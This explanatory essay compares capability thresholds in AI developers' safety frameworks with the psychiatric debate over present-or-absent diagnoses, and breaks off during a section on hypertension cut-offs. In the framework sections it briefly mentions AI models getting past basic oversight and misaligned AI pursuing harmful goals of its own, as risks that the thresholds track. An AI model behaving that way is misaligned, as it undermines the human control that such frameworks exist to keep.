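# Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks and the psychiatric case against all-or-nothing categories

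## What does it mean for an AI model to cross a capability threshold?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve developers had one by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Most frameworks concentrate on AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out or assists cyberattacks, or automates AI research.

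Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), limits on who may use the model, and filters that block dangerous requests. The developer tests a new model and then issues a formal finding, here called the verdict, on whether it has crossed the threshold. If a framework sets several thresholds for one danger, they divide models into ordered classes, or tiers.

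A verdict on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is categorical: it sorts models into classes and records no degrees within a class. A dimensional approach would place each model on a scale, as a thermometer reading does with a patient. Getting classes from a scale requires choosing a cut-off where one class ends and the next begins, as doctors do when they call 38°C a fever.

Developers could base thresholds on something other than capability, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, weighs the main alternatives in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to measure, but a compute threshold can include harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. A threshold based on risk itself would be the most direct. Aviation regulators use one when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight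 hour, but they have accident records and well-understood failures to work from, which AI developers lack. The Forum regards capability as a workable compromise. However, compute and probability already have numerical scales, while most capability thresholds are written descriptions with no agreed scale, so the developer has to decide where the cut-off lies by interpreting the description in light of the evidence.

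### From what a model can do to what its developer must do

The procedures in the three frameworks described below separate four layers: what the model can do, how it scores on tests, the verdict, and the safeguards that follow. None of the frameworks sets out its steps in quite this way.

How much a model can help someone make biological weapons, for example, is a matter of degree. One model might save a novice a few days of reading, another might help the same person get past failures that would have ended the project, and any amount of help in between is possible. Whether this ability grows smoothly or in jumps from one generation of models to the next is a separate, empirical question. Nobody observes the ability directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find better ways to draw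 out a model's abilities.

Test scores also come in degrees. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and its biology tests span five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. This cut-off is not binding. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, receives the scores and can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by outside experts. Its decision also depends on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", which includes how much the committee trusts the tests.

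The verdict discards differences of degree. Suppose the indicative threshold on some test were 80%, and three models scored 40%, 79% and 81%. The models at 79% and 81% are practically identical, but if the committee simply follows the scores, it puts the model at 79% in the same class as the one at 40%. A deep dive can postpone the verdict and may well improve it, but the procedure has no lasting category between crossed and not crossed.

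When a developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it must have safeguards at a given level. Those safeguards can be stronger or weaker, and Google DeepMind, for instance, grades its security on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the plainest version of the rule, stating that the company will deem the risk from a model below every threshold acceptable for further development and deployment. In practice, developers sometimes act earlier than this rule requires. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and Google DeepMind applies some protections before its thresholds demand them. Developers then make a second yes-or-no judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes a recommendation on this too,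 and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

### OpenAI's two tiers, which used to be four

OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. It reaches Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of opening a qualitatively new route "with no ready precedent". A model at High must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical must also have them during development. Under the 2025 text, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

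For example, a model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give novices enough "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to make a biological or chemical threat of a known kind. Novices are people with some basic technical training in a relevant field, and "counterfactual" means help beyond what they could have got from the tools available in 2021.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had four tiers: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The lower tiers did give some information about a model. METR notes, for example, that OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium because it could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. But no safeguard depended on Low or Medium, and OpenAI dropped both in April 2025, explaining in its change log that they "were not operationally involved" in its work. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*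 (2025), presents the change as a move to two clear thresholds, each tied to specific commitments.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the loss of the lower tiers. He conceded that any decent model was by then at least Medium, and that everyone had agreed Medium models were fit for release. But he valued the tiers because they established a scale, from 0.0 for no danger to 4.0 for Critical, which helped people think about how dangerous a model was. His use of decimals shows that he was treating the tiers as points on a continuous scale. OpenAI needed them to trigger action, and a tier that triggers nothing doesn't serve that purpose. Both views are reasonable, and the disagreement is a small example of the larger dispute over categories and degrees.

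On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its two-tier framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company placed a model at Critical for the first time, for cybersecurity, still under the existing framework. The safety posts OpenAI listed between 7 October and 9 November 2026 include no new version of the framework.

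### Google DeepMind adds a lower tier

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow those paths. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and machine-learning research. In the weapons category, a model reaches the level if it "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means the help a model provides compared with a world without generative AI.

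In April 2026, a year after OpenAI removed its lower tiers, Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels beneath some of its Critical Capability Levels. The aim was to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The new weapons level concerns attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Unlike OpenAI's old Medium tier, it sets a condition for external release. Google DeepMind must first assess the risk that remains after safeguards and judge it acceptable. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, the company must also produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the deployment is safe enough.

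Another of Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels concerns a model's ability to understand its own situation and get past basic oversight. A model reaches this level when, without further safeguards, that ability means "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Whether a model meets this definition depends partly on the model and partly on what Google DeepMind knows about it, so two equally able models could fall on different sides of the threshold if the company understood one of them better.

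Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company estimates how close it is to the level itself. If the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, the company may do no more than set a new alert threshold. The staff who make the assessment therefore estimate distance, even though they must finally decide whether the model has reached the level.

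### Anthropic keeps its thresholds and drops its ladder

Until February 2026, Anthropic tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a series of numbered standards of protection. When a model crossed certain thresholds, the company had to move up to the next standard. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February, as a comprehensive rewrite. The policy is no longer organised around these levels, although some safeguards are still called "ASL-3".

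Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4 of 8 July, still lists four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings (systems that might pursue harmful goals of their own while people rely on them heavily), and automated research in key fields. The threshold for high-stakes settings depends on how much access people have given the system as well as on the model's abilities, so the same model could be above it in one company and below it in another.

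A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. It attributes this split to competition between developers. The industry-wide recommendations call for "a strong argument" that risk is under control, with no fixed list of protections. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic discusses whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds.

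Anthropic therefore still judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, but that judgment determines the safeguards less strictly than it did under the ladder of safety levels. Some requirements still follow automatically. For example, a model past the automated-research threshold counts as "highly capable", and if a Risk Report on such a model leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, Anthropic must have the report externally reviewed.

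### Where the cut-off sits

The three weapons thresholds describe much the same model, which brings a weapon that could kill on a large scale within reach of people with modest skill or means. Each also depends on words of degree: "meaningful" assistance, harm at "severe" scale, the ability to "significantly" help. A test score can't determine how much help is significant, so somebody has to decide, and that decision is the cut-off even if nobody writes down a number.

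Thresholds for automated AI research are more quantitative. Anthropic will treat its threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible main cause. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one. If compute and better algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, and a year at double pace brings 9 × 9 = 81 times. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a comparable test, which is met if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace continues for several months. Google DeepMind has two levels for machine-learning research, neither with an exact figure. A model reaches the first if its use has left AI progress "substantially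 accelerating from historical rates", and the second if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

A numerical threshold is easier to check, but it is still abrupt. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace would fall short of Anthropic's doubling test, and the company acknowledges that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible. The test also still requires judgement, because Anthropic must decide what caused the acceleration.

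A cut-off need not be arbitrary. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold by a qualitatively new route to harm, which implies that the danger changes in kind at that point. If that is true, the threshold marks a boundary that already existed. But OpenAI defines High as a significant increase in an existing danger, which is a difference of degree, so the company could have set that threshold a little higher or lower without misdescribing anything.

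Legislators and regulators have also built thresholds into their rules. METR quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, which may have several tiers. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address these requirements and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. A company that wanted to abandon classes altogether would now have to consider its legal obligations.

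A developer's verdict that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold resembles a psychiatric diagnosis, which is either present or absent even though the symptoms behind it vary by degree. Critics have complained for decades that such diagnoses force a cut-off onto a continuum and then treat people on either side of it as different in kind. Developers use their verdicts to decide which protections a model needs, and a cut-off can be useful for that even if it doesn't match a natural boundary, so it is unclear whether the same complaint applies.

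## What is wrong with present-or-absent diagnosis in psychiatry?

The psychiatric complaint is largely about one book, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), in which the American Psychiatric Association sets out the criteria for each diagnosis. Since the third edition, in 1980, the manual has defined many disorders by a list of symptoms, with rules on how long they must last and how severe they must be, and a person who has enough of them receives the diagnosis. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab (2023) explains in *Are Critiques of DSM/ICD as Devastating for Psychiatric Diagnosis* that these explicit criteria were meant to make two examiners more likely to reach the same diagnosis. A larger hope for the third edition was that researchers who studied patients grouped this way would eventually discover a distinct disease underlying each diagnosis.

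Major depression is a typical case. DSM-5 lists nine symptoms: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, physical agitation or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. A patient needs at least five over the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must cause significant distress or interfere with ordinary life. A person with four symptoms does not qualify, however severe they are, and neither does a person with every symptom except depressed mood and loss of interest. Zimmerman and Galione (2010) trace the list to a research group at Washington University and describe it as essentially unchanged in 30 years.

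A diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, a lasting pattern of unstable moods, relationships and self-image, also requires five of nine criteria, but none is compulsory.

### Counting the ways to qualify

Diagnostic rules that require a minimum number of symptoms let very different patients qualify. Borderline personality disorder requires at least five of nine criteria, which patients can meet in 256 ways. Depression also requires at least five of nine symptoms, but one must be depressed mood or loss of interest, which reduces the number of combinations to 227. Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020) give both totals in *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity*, along with 42 for generalised anxiety disorder (at least three of six symptoms) and 4,017 for catatonia (at least three of twelve).

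Two people who each meet five of the nine criteria for borderline personality disorder may have only one in common. The same is true of major depression, where the shared criterion can cover opposite problems. One patient might have depressed mood, poor appetite, insomnia, fatigue and trouble concentrating. Another might have lost interest in everything, sleep twelve hours a day, and be agitated, full of guilt and preoccupied with death. Both have major depression, but the only criterion they share is disturbed sleep. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* reports roughly 1,000 symptom combinations that qualify for the diagnosis if one counts such opposites separately, along with other symptoms that the manual lumps together.

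Critics have raised at least five objections to present-or-absent diagnosis and often conflate them, though evidence for one may not support another. They argue that no natural boundary separates people who have a disorder from people who don't, and that the manual draws its line arbitrarily, whether or not such a boundary exists. They also complain that patients with the same label can be quite different, that doctors and researchers neglect people who fall just short of a diagnosis, and that clinicians can't reliably tell which side of the line a patient is on.

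### Looking for a natural boundary

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Meehl and colleagues began to develop taxometric methods, which are statistical tests of whether a set of symptoms reflects a taxon or a continuous dimension. A taxon is a class with a real boundary in nature, not one that people drew for convenience. Nobody can observe such a boundary directly, so the tests look for signs of it in how the symptoms correlate.

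One of the tests, MAXCOV, works roughly as follows. Researchers rank people by one symptom, cut the ranking into slices, and measure how strongly two other symptoms rise and fall together within each slice. If there are two real groups, the symptoms go together mainly because members of one group tend to have them all and members of the other don't. The two symptoms are therefore only weakly related in the lowest slice, where nearly everybody belongs to the healthy group, and in the highest, where nearly everybody belongs to the ill one. They are strongly related in the middle, where a slice contains both groups, so a graph of the results has a peak. If the symptoms reflect a single dimension, there is normally no peak.

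Researchers used to judge these graphs by eye. Since 2007 most have used the Comparison Curve Fit Index, which compares the real graph with graphs from two sets of simulated data, one with a taxon and one with only a dimension. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a result below 0.45 favours a dimension, a result above 0.55 favours a taxon, and anything in between is ambiguous.

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. A dimension fitted better in 75.7% of the findings and a taxon in 16.7%, while 7.6% were ambiguous. The paper sorted the findings into 17 domains, none of which clearly favoured taxa. Mood disorders, including depression, and personality disorders, including borderline, were clearly dimensional. Mental disorders as a whole averaged 0.42 on the index and normal psychological variation, such as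 personality, averaged 0.36, but the difference was not statistically significant. The averages for eating disorders, substance use and childhood disorders were just above 0.5, with margins of error that spanned 0.5, so it remains unclear whether these are dimensions or taxa.

Haslam and colleagues found that samples of patients produced no more taxa than samples of the general public, with average scores of 0.401 and 0.410 respectively. If the tests were missing taxa simply because most disorders are rare, the patient samples should have produced more.

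An average could easily hide a few real categories among the 53 findings in favour of a taxon. Haslam and colleagues searched these findings for conditions in which separate research groups had found a taxon and most findings favoured one. Six psychological conditions qualified: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of rage), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. Depression did not, because the findings against a taxon outnumbered those in favour. The support for the six is thin. Most had only one replication, the findings on paedophilia split four to three, and suicide risk would no longer qualify if one counted a contrary result on suicidal thoughts.

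Autism is the only one of the six that researchers have studied as widely as the major disorders, and the evidence that it is a taxon has since weakened. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed four studies that had found autism to be a taxon. All four had, or probably had, combined participants from different sources, such as clinics and the general public. This leaves out most people with intermediate levels of autistic traits, so the sampling may have created the gap that the studies found.

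Toffalini and colleagues showed how strong the effect could be by simulating a continuous trait and diagnosing the top 1% of people. In each of 1,000 runs, they combined 1,000 people from the simulated population with 1,000 who had the diagnosis. The index wrongly indicated a taxon every time, with a median of 0.88. The median fell to 0.47 when they drew 2,000 people from the population without adding extra cases.

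The second figure, 0.47, is also a problem for the tests. The simulated trait had no boundary, yet its score falls in the ambiguous range, so the index can be much less decisive than earlier simulations suggested, in which it was right 99.4% of the time. Haslam and colleagues had found no general link between mixed samples and higher scores, so the problem with the autism studies may not explain the other taxa. A condition could also be a hybrid of taxon and dimension, in which people belong to classes and vary by degree within them. In *How does dimensional diagnosis change psychopathology research?*, a chapter edited by Hopwood and Sharp (2026), Baskin-Sommers, Lam and Paskewitz point to studies that support such hybrid models. For depression and borderline personality disorder, though, the evidence against a natural boundary is strong.

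### Four symptoms or five

A cutoff on a continuum could still be sensible if something important changed there, such as the risk of becoming ill again. In *Boundaries of Major Depression*, Kendler and Gardner (1998) tested whether anything changes at five symptoms. They interviewed more than 2,000 women from a population register of twins in Virginia, up to three times each over about five years. At each interview they asked about symptoms in the past year, and counted any period with at least three symptoms, including depressed mood or loss of interest, as a mild depressive episode.

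The researchers then checked whether each woman had major depression later on and whether her twin sister had ever had it. The sister's history gives some indication of shared genetic and environmental causes. If major depression were a separate condition that began at five symptoms, risk should have risen much more between four and five symptoms than between three and four or between five and six.

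They found no such jump. Risk rose in a roughly straight line with the number of symptoms, and adding a break to the line did not significantly improve the fit for either outcome. Women with only three or four symptoms were more likely to have major depression later than women who had not had even a mild episode, and their sisters were more likely to have had it too.

The manual's other two requirements, for duration and severity, did no better. Women whose episodes had lasted 5 to 13 days, too short for a diagnosis, had a slightly higher risk of later depression than women whose episodes had lasted between two weeks and two months. The risk jumped among women whose symptoms had severely disrupted their lives, but that is well above the severity the manual requires, and there was no corresponding jump in the sisters' risk.

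This is good evidence that the line is arbitrary, at least as a guide to these two outcomes, but weaker evidence about natural boundaries. The participants were all white women who had to remember a year's symptoms, and errors of memory could have blurred a real division. Kendler and Gardner also point out that they did not test directly for a discrete syndrome. They conclude that if one exists, the DSM criteria are not good at detecting it. Still, results elsewhere point the same way. Kessler and colleagues, whom Kendler and Gardner cite, divided people in a national survey into those with two to four symptoms, five or six, and seven or more. Impairment, number of episodes and the frequency of psychiatric disorders among parents all rose from each group to the next.

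The twin study also supports the complaint about people just below the line, who clearly differed from people without depression. McGorry, Hickie and colleagues (2025), in *New diagnosis in psychiatry*, argue that arbitrary criteria and rigid admission rules turn a soft border between health and illness into a hard one. They write that this excludes many people who would benefit from care and makes others wait until they are more seriously ill. They admit that a softer border also has dangers, including overdiagnosis, which they think has already surged in autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

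It is harder to say how many people below the diagnostic threshold need treatment, because Kendler and Gardner measured risk, and a person can have a raised risk of depression without benefiting from treatment now. Their results give doctors a reason to monitor somebody with four symptoms, but perhaps not to do more.

### Unlike patients under one label

Most of the 227 possible combinations turn up in clinics. Zimmerman and colleagues found 170 of them among 1,566 psychiatric outpatients, according to *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*.

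Counting symptom combinations can exaggerate how much patients vary. Nunes and colleagues point out that if 99.999% of depressed patients had exactly the same symptoms and the rest were spread over the other 226 combinations, the count would still be 227, although almost all patients would be alike. They prefer measures that take account of how common each combination is. In one set of survey data they discuss, two people with depression chosen at random had a 96% chance of having different combinations of symptoms, and so a 4% chance of having the same one. That is as much variety as 25 equally common combinations would produce (1 ÷ 0.04 = 25), which is considerable but far less than the count of 227 suggests.

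Patients with the same diagnosis also differ in severity. Psychologists often compare a group of people who have a diagnosis with a group who don't, recording each person as 1 or 0. Christopher Conway, another contributor to the chapter edited by Hopwood and Sharp, objects that this treats all the cases as equally ill. Some of them will have more in common with the typical healthy participant than with the typical patient. (In terms of the depression criteria, a person with five symptoms is one step from a person with four and four steps from a person with nine.)

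Conway gives an example of what researchers can do instead. Craske and colleagues developed a therapy for people who feel little pleasure or other positive emotion. They recruited people who scored very low on positive emotion, regardless of diagnosis. If they had recruited patients with major depression, some would not have had the problem the therapy was for, because loss of pleasure is not essential to that diagnosis.

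A mixed category can also mislead researchers about causes. According to one theory, people with major depression bring more stressful events on themselves, for example by losing a job through absence. Conway and colleagues followed 800 young people from age 15 to 20 and found this link. But when they separated what depression shares with the other emotional disorders from what is specific to it, most of the link came from the shared part.

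### Two clinicians, one patient

A main reason for introducing explicit criteria was to get clinicians to agree, and McGorry and colleagues accept that agreement improved markedly, at least in research. But clinicians still often disagree about depression. Before publishing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association ran field trials in which different clinicians interviewed the same patients on separate occasions. Researchers usually measure such agreement with kappa, which is 0 if the clinicians agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. For major depression, kappa was 0.28, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports as "questionable". If each clinician had diagnosed depression in half of the patients, they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed about 64% of the time.

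Other diagnoses were more reliable in the same trials. The psychiatrist Florian Seemüller, writing in *DSM-5: a collection of psychiatrist views on the changes, controversies, and future directions*, lists kappas of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (broadly, dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.56 for bipolar I disorder. These diagnoses are also either present or absent, so the present-or-absent format alone can't explain the low kappa for depression.

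The way clinicians conduct interviews is probably part of the explanation. For *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* (2026), trained interviewers followed a fixed script, and a second rater judged a tenth of the interviews from video. Their kappa for major depression was 0.84. This was an easier test than the field trials because both raters heard the same answers. A patient who sees two clinicians on different days may tell them different things or may have changed. Even a script doesn't guarantee agreement in that situation. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* describes 60 people who took a standardised interview twice, about nine days apart. Kappa was 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

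In ordinary practice, clinicians may not count symptoms at all. Aftab cites a survey in which only about half regularly referred to the specific criteria, and says that most compare the patient with a typical case they have learned to recognise. Zimmerman and Galione describe a programme that trained primary care doctors to assess depression. Even after the training, the doctors checked at least five of the nine criteria in only 70% of consultations, so in the other 30% they can't have established that a patient had five symptoms.

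None of these studies shows how much of the disagreement concerns patients near the diagnostic threshold, which is what the objection is about. Much of it probably does, because a clinician who overlooks one symptom will miss depression in a patient with five symptoms but still diagnose it in a patient with eight. Of the 227 symptom combinations that qualify for the diagnosis, 105 have exactly five symptoms, so missing any one of them would change the result. The proportion of patients in this position depends on how common each combination is.

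In *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology*, Markon, Chmielewski and Miller (2011) pooled 58 studies with 59,575 participants to compare present-or-absent measures of mental disorder with continuous ones, which give a score. They estimated that switching to a continuous measure raises reliability, the consistency of the results, by 15% and validity, how closely a measure tracks the things it should be related to, by 37%. Validity of this kind is usually a correlation, so if a present-or-absent diagnosis correlated 0.30 with some outcome, a continuous score would correlate about 0.41. The improvement appeared across types of sample and disorder, with little sign of exceptions, and was large enough to let researchers nearly halve the number of participants they need.

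Markon and colleagues showed that clinicians and researchers lose useful information when they record only the diagnosis. This is not further proof that disorders are continuous. A score can outperform a yes-or-no diagnosis even when there is a real boundary, because it distinguishes obvious cases from doubtful ones.

### Disorders and measurements

Even if psychiatrists could measure every symptom perfectly, depression would have no natural boundary, and patients with the same diagnosis would still differ. These two objections are about what disorders are. Perfect measurement would, however, remove the problem of unreliable diagnoses. The neglect of people just below the diagnostic threshold is also a measurement problem, in a looser sense, because a result of "absent" doesn't distinguish four symptoms from none, even when the clinician knows exactly how many the patient has.

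The placement of the line could belong to either group. If depression were a taxon, a misplaced line would be a measurement error that better data could correct. If depression is continuous, as the evidence suggests, no point on the scale is correct until somebody decides what the diagnosis is for.

Replacing the diagnosis with a single score would help with the measurement problems. A patient with four symptoms would score four, and a clinician who missed a symptom would be off by one point instead of reversing the diagnosis. But a single score would do little to distinguish patients with different symptoms. The person with insomnia and poor appetite and the person who sleeps twelve hours and thinks about death would both score five. Telling them apart takes several scores, one for each kind of problem, and some of the dimensional systems psychiatrists have proposed use this approach.

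## Why does psychiatry still use cut-offs?

The American Psychiatric Association accepts much of the case against its own manual, the DSM. The DSM chapter *Assessment Measures* reports growing evidence in favour of dimensional concepts and lists failings of categories, including the lack of natural boundaries between disorders, the many patients who qualify for several diagnoses at once, and treatments that aren't specific to any one diagnosis. Yet a patient still needs five of nine symptoms to be diagnosed with major depression. Defenders of the cut-offs have given several reasons for keeping them, some much better than others.

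### Useful without a natural boundary

In *Distinguishing between the validity and utility of psychiatric diagnoses* (2003), the psychiatrists Kendell and Jablensky call a diagnosis valid only if researchers have shown that a natural boundary separates it from other disorders. They call it useful if it gives a clinician information about the likely outcome, the response to treatment or the causes. They found little evidence that most diagnoses are valid in this sense, but judged many of them highly useful and described them as "invaluable working concepts for clinicians".

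Schizophrenia is one of the stronger examples. In *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, published in Psychiatric Times, Pies and Ruffalo cite research in which the diagnosis predicted patients' condition 13 years later. They call such diagnoses "practical kinds", a term borrowed from the philosopher and psychologist Peter Zachar. These are stable patterns that clinicians can identify more or less reliably, unlike natural kinds such as gold, which exist whether or not anyone classifies them.

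*A reappraisal of Kendell and Jablensky's account of validity* disputes the strict definition of validity, arguing that insisting on natural gaps can make a diagnosis less valid. If many otherwise unrelated problems occur together in a syndrome, researchers can infer a common cause, and a narrower category with clear boundaries may give them less evidence for one. The psychiatrist Nassir Ghaemi takes nearly the opposite position in "Utility without validity is useless", his contribution to a debate in the journal of the World Psychiatric Association. The title's claim seems too strong, because doctors can use a diagnosis to predict an illness's course without knowing whether the illness has a natural boundary.

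Still, the distinction between validity and utility justifies the category better than it justifies the cut-off. A doctor learns a lot from hearing that a patient has depression rather than schizophrenia, but much less from hearing that the patient has five symptoms rather than four, since Kendler and Gardner's twin study found no jump in risk at that point. The number five didn't come from research either. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the DSM's third edition, explained that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much," as Aftab recalls in *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Psychiatry at the Margins, 2026). The minimum duration for prolonged grief disorder was reportedly set at 12 months, longer than the research supported, for fear of a public backlash.

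Aftab doesn't object to using an expert's best guess as a starting point. He wants the manual to disclose what evidence, if any, supports each threshold and when a different threshold would serve a different clinical goal.

### From scores to classes and back

Kraemer, Noda and O'Hara argued in 2004 that categorical and dimensional approaches are equivalent in principle and suit different purposes. A clinician or researcher can turn a scale into a category by choosing a cut-off, or a category into a scale by, for instance, counting the symptoms behind the diagnosis. Aftab, Allen Frances and colleagues apply similar reasoning in a guide for clinicians, excerpted in Aftab's newsletter Psychiatry at the Margins. Categories are convenient in the clinic because many clinical decisions are binary, but researchers lose data and statistical power when they divide a scale into categories.

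The two approaches are equivalent only if someone records the symptom count. A record that says only that the diagnosis is present doesn't show whether the patient had, for example, seven symptoms. Kraemer's later paper, *DSM categories and dimensions in clinical and research contexts*, proposes solving this by keeping every DSM diagnosis and adding a scale to each.

Scales can mislead too. Ronald Kessler points out in *The categorical versus dimensional assessment controversy in the sociology of mental illness* (2002) that a score is useful for studying factors associated with distress only if the association is constant across the relevant range of severity. Suppose losing a job greatly increased mild distress but had no effect on severe depression. A researcher who fitted one line through all the scores would get an average of the two effects, which would be wrong for both groups. Kessler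 recommends using categories and scales together.

There may also be real thresholds on a continuous scale. Aftab, Frances and colleagues give the example of hearing a voice while falling asleep, which healthy people sometimes do and which differs in kind from the psychosis of schizophrenia, even if a rating scale measures both on one continuum. They also suggest that beyond a certain level symptoms may sustain each other, as when insomnia causes fatigue and worry, which make it harder to sleep. A person could then switch between a depressed and a healthy state even though symptoms vary smoothly across the population. This is a serious possibility, and a survey that assesses each person only once could easily miss it. But the tipping point might be three symptoms for one patient and seven for another, so it would not justify a single cut-off of five for everybody.

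### Decisions that have to be yes or no

*Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced* (Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger, 2022) argued for continuous dimensions in place of present-or-absent diagnoses. The psychologist Edmund Sonuga‐Barke (*If it don't fit, don't force it?*, 2022) sympathised with much of this case but doubted that it would work in a clinic, because somebody has to decide who gets treatment, and dimensional models then "inevitably collapse into binary judgements".

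Sonuga-Barke adds that these decisions rarely depend on one scale. When a child has borderline symptoms of ADHD, a clinician needs to know how long they have lasted, whether they appear in more than one setting, whether they are unusual for the child's age, how much they interfere with daily life, and whether another condition explains them. People making such complicated decisions with little time tend to use rules of thumb, such as comparing the patient with a typical case. Sonuga-Barke leaves open whether clinical decisions must be categorical and wants researchers to find out.

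Even if treatment decisions must be yes-or-no, different decisions could have different cut-offs. A doctor might offer a self-help course to a patient with four symptoms and suggest drugs only to patients with seven. Treatment also comes in degrees. For milder episodes, McGorry and colleagues suggest that a low-intensity approach, or waiting for a short time, might be best. So each yes-or-no decision needs a cut-off, but one diagnosis doesn't have to provide the cut-off for all of them.

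Psychiatry still uses cut-offs partly because institutions rely on diagnoses. *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026), the main paper from the committee planning the next DSM, reports that American insurers use the manual's criteria to decide what to reimburse, even though the billing codes come from a different classification. It gives the example of Rett syndrome, a developmental disorder that DSM-5 dropped after researchers had found its genetic cause. Some insurers then stopped paying for treatment of the psychiatric symptoms that go with it, although the patients were as ill as before.

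Aftab, Frances and colleagues add that nearly all treatment guidelines and drug approvals refer to the existing categories, and that courts and administrators use them too. In the surveys they summarise, most clinicians used the DSM or its international counterpart for administration or billing even when they were dissatisfied with it. These uses are a good reason to change the categories carefully. They also explain why the cut-offs have survived, but they don't show whether the cut-offs are in the right place.

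### When the line for high blood pressure moved

Defenders of psychiatric cut-offs often compare them with the cut-off for high blood pressure. Blood pressure is continuous, but for years American doctors diagnosed high blood pressure at 140/90, where the first number is the pressure when the heart beats and the second is the pressure between beats. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the cut-off to 130/80.

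Millions more American adults were classed as having hypertension, though their blood pressure had not changed. According to MDedge, a medical news service, the share of adults with hypertension rose from roughly 32% to 46%, or by about 30 million people. HCPLive's *New hypertension guidelines controversial but beneficial* puts the increase at 31.3 million, and Sara Berg, in *BP guideline, 1 year later*, puts it at 32.3 million.

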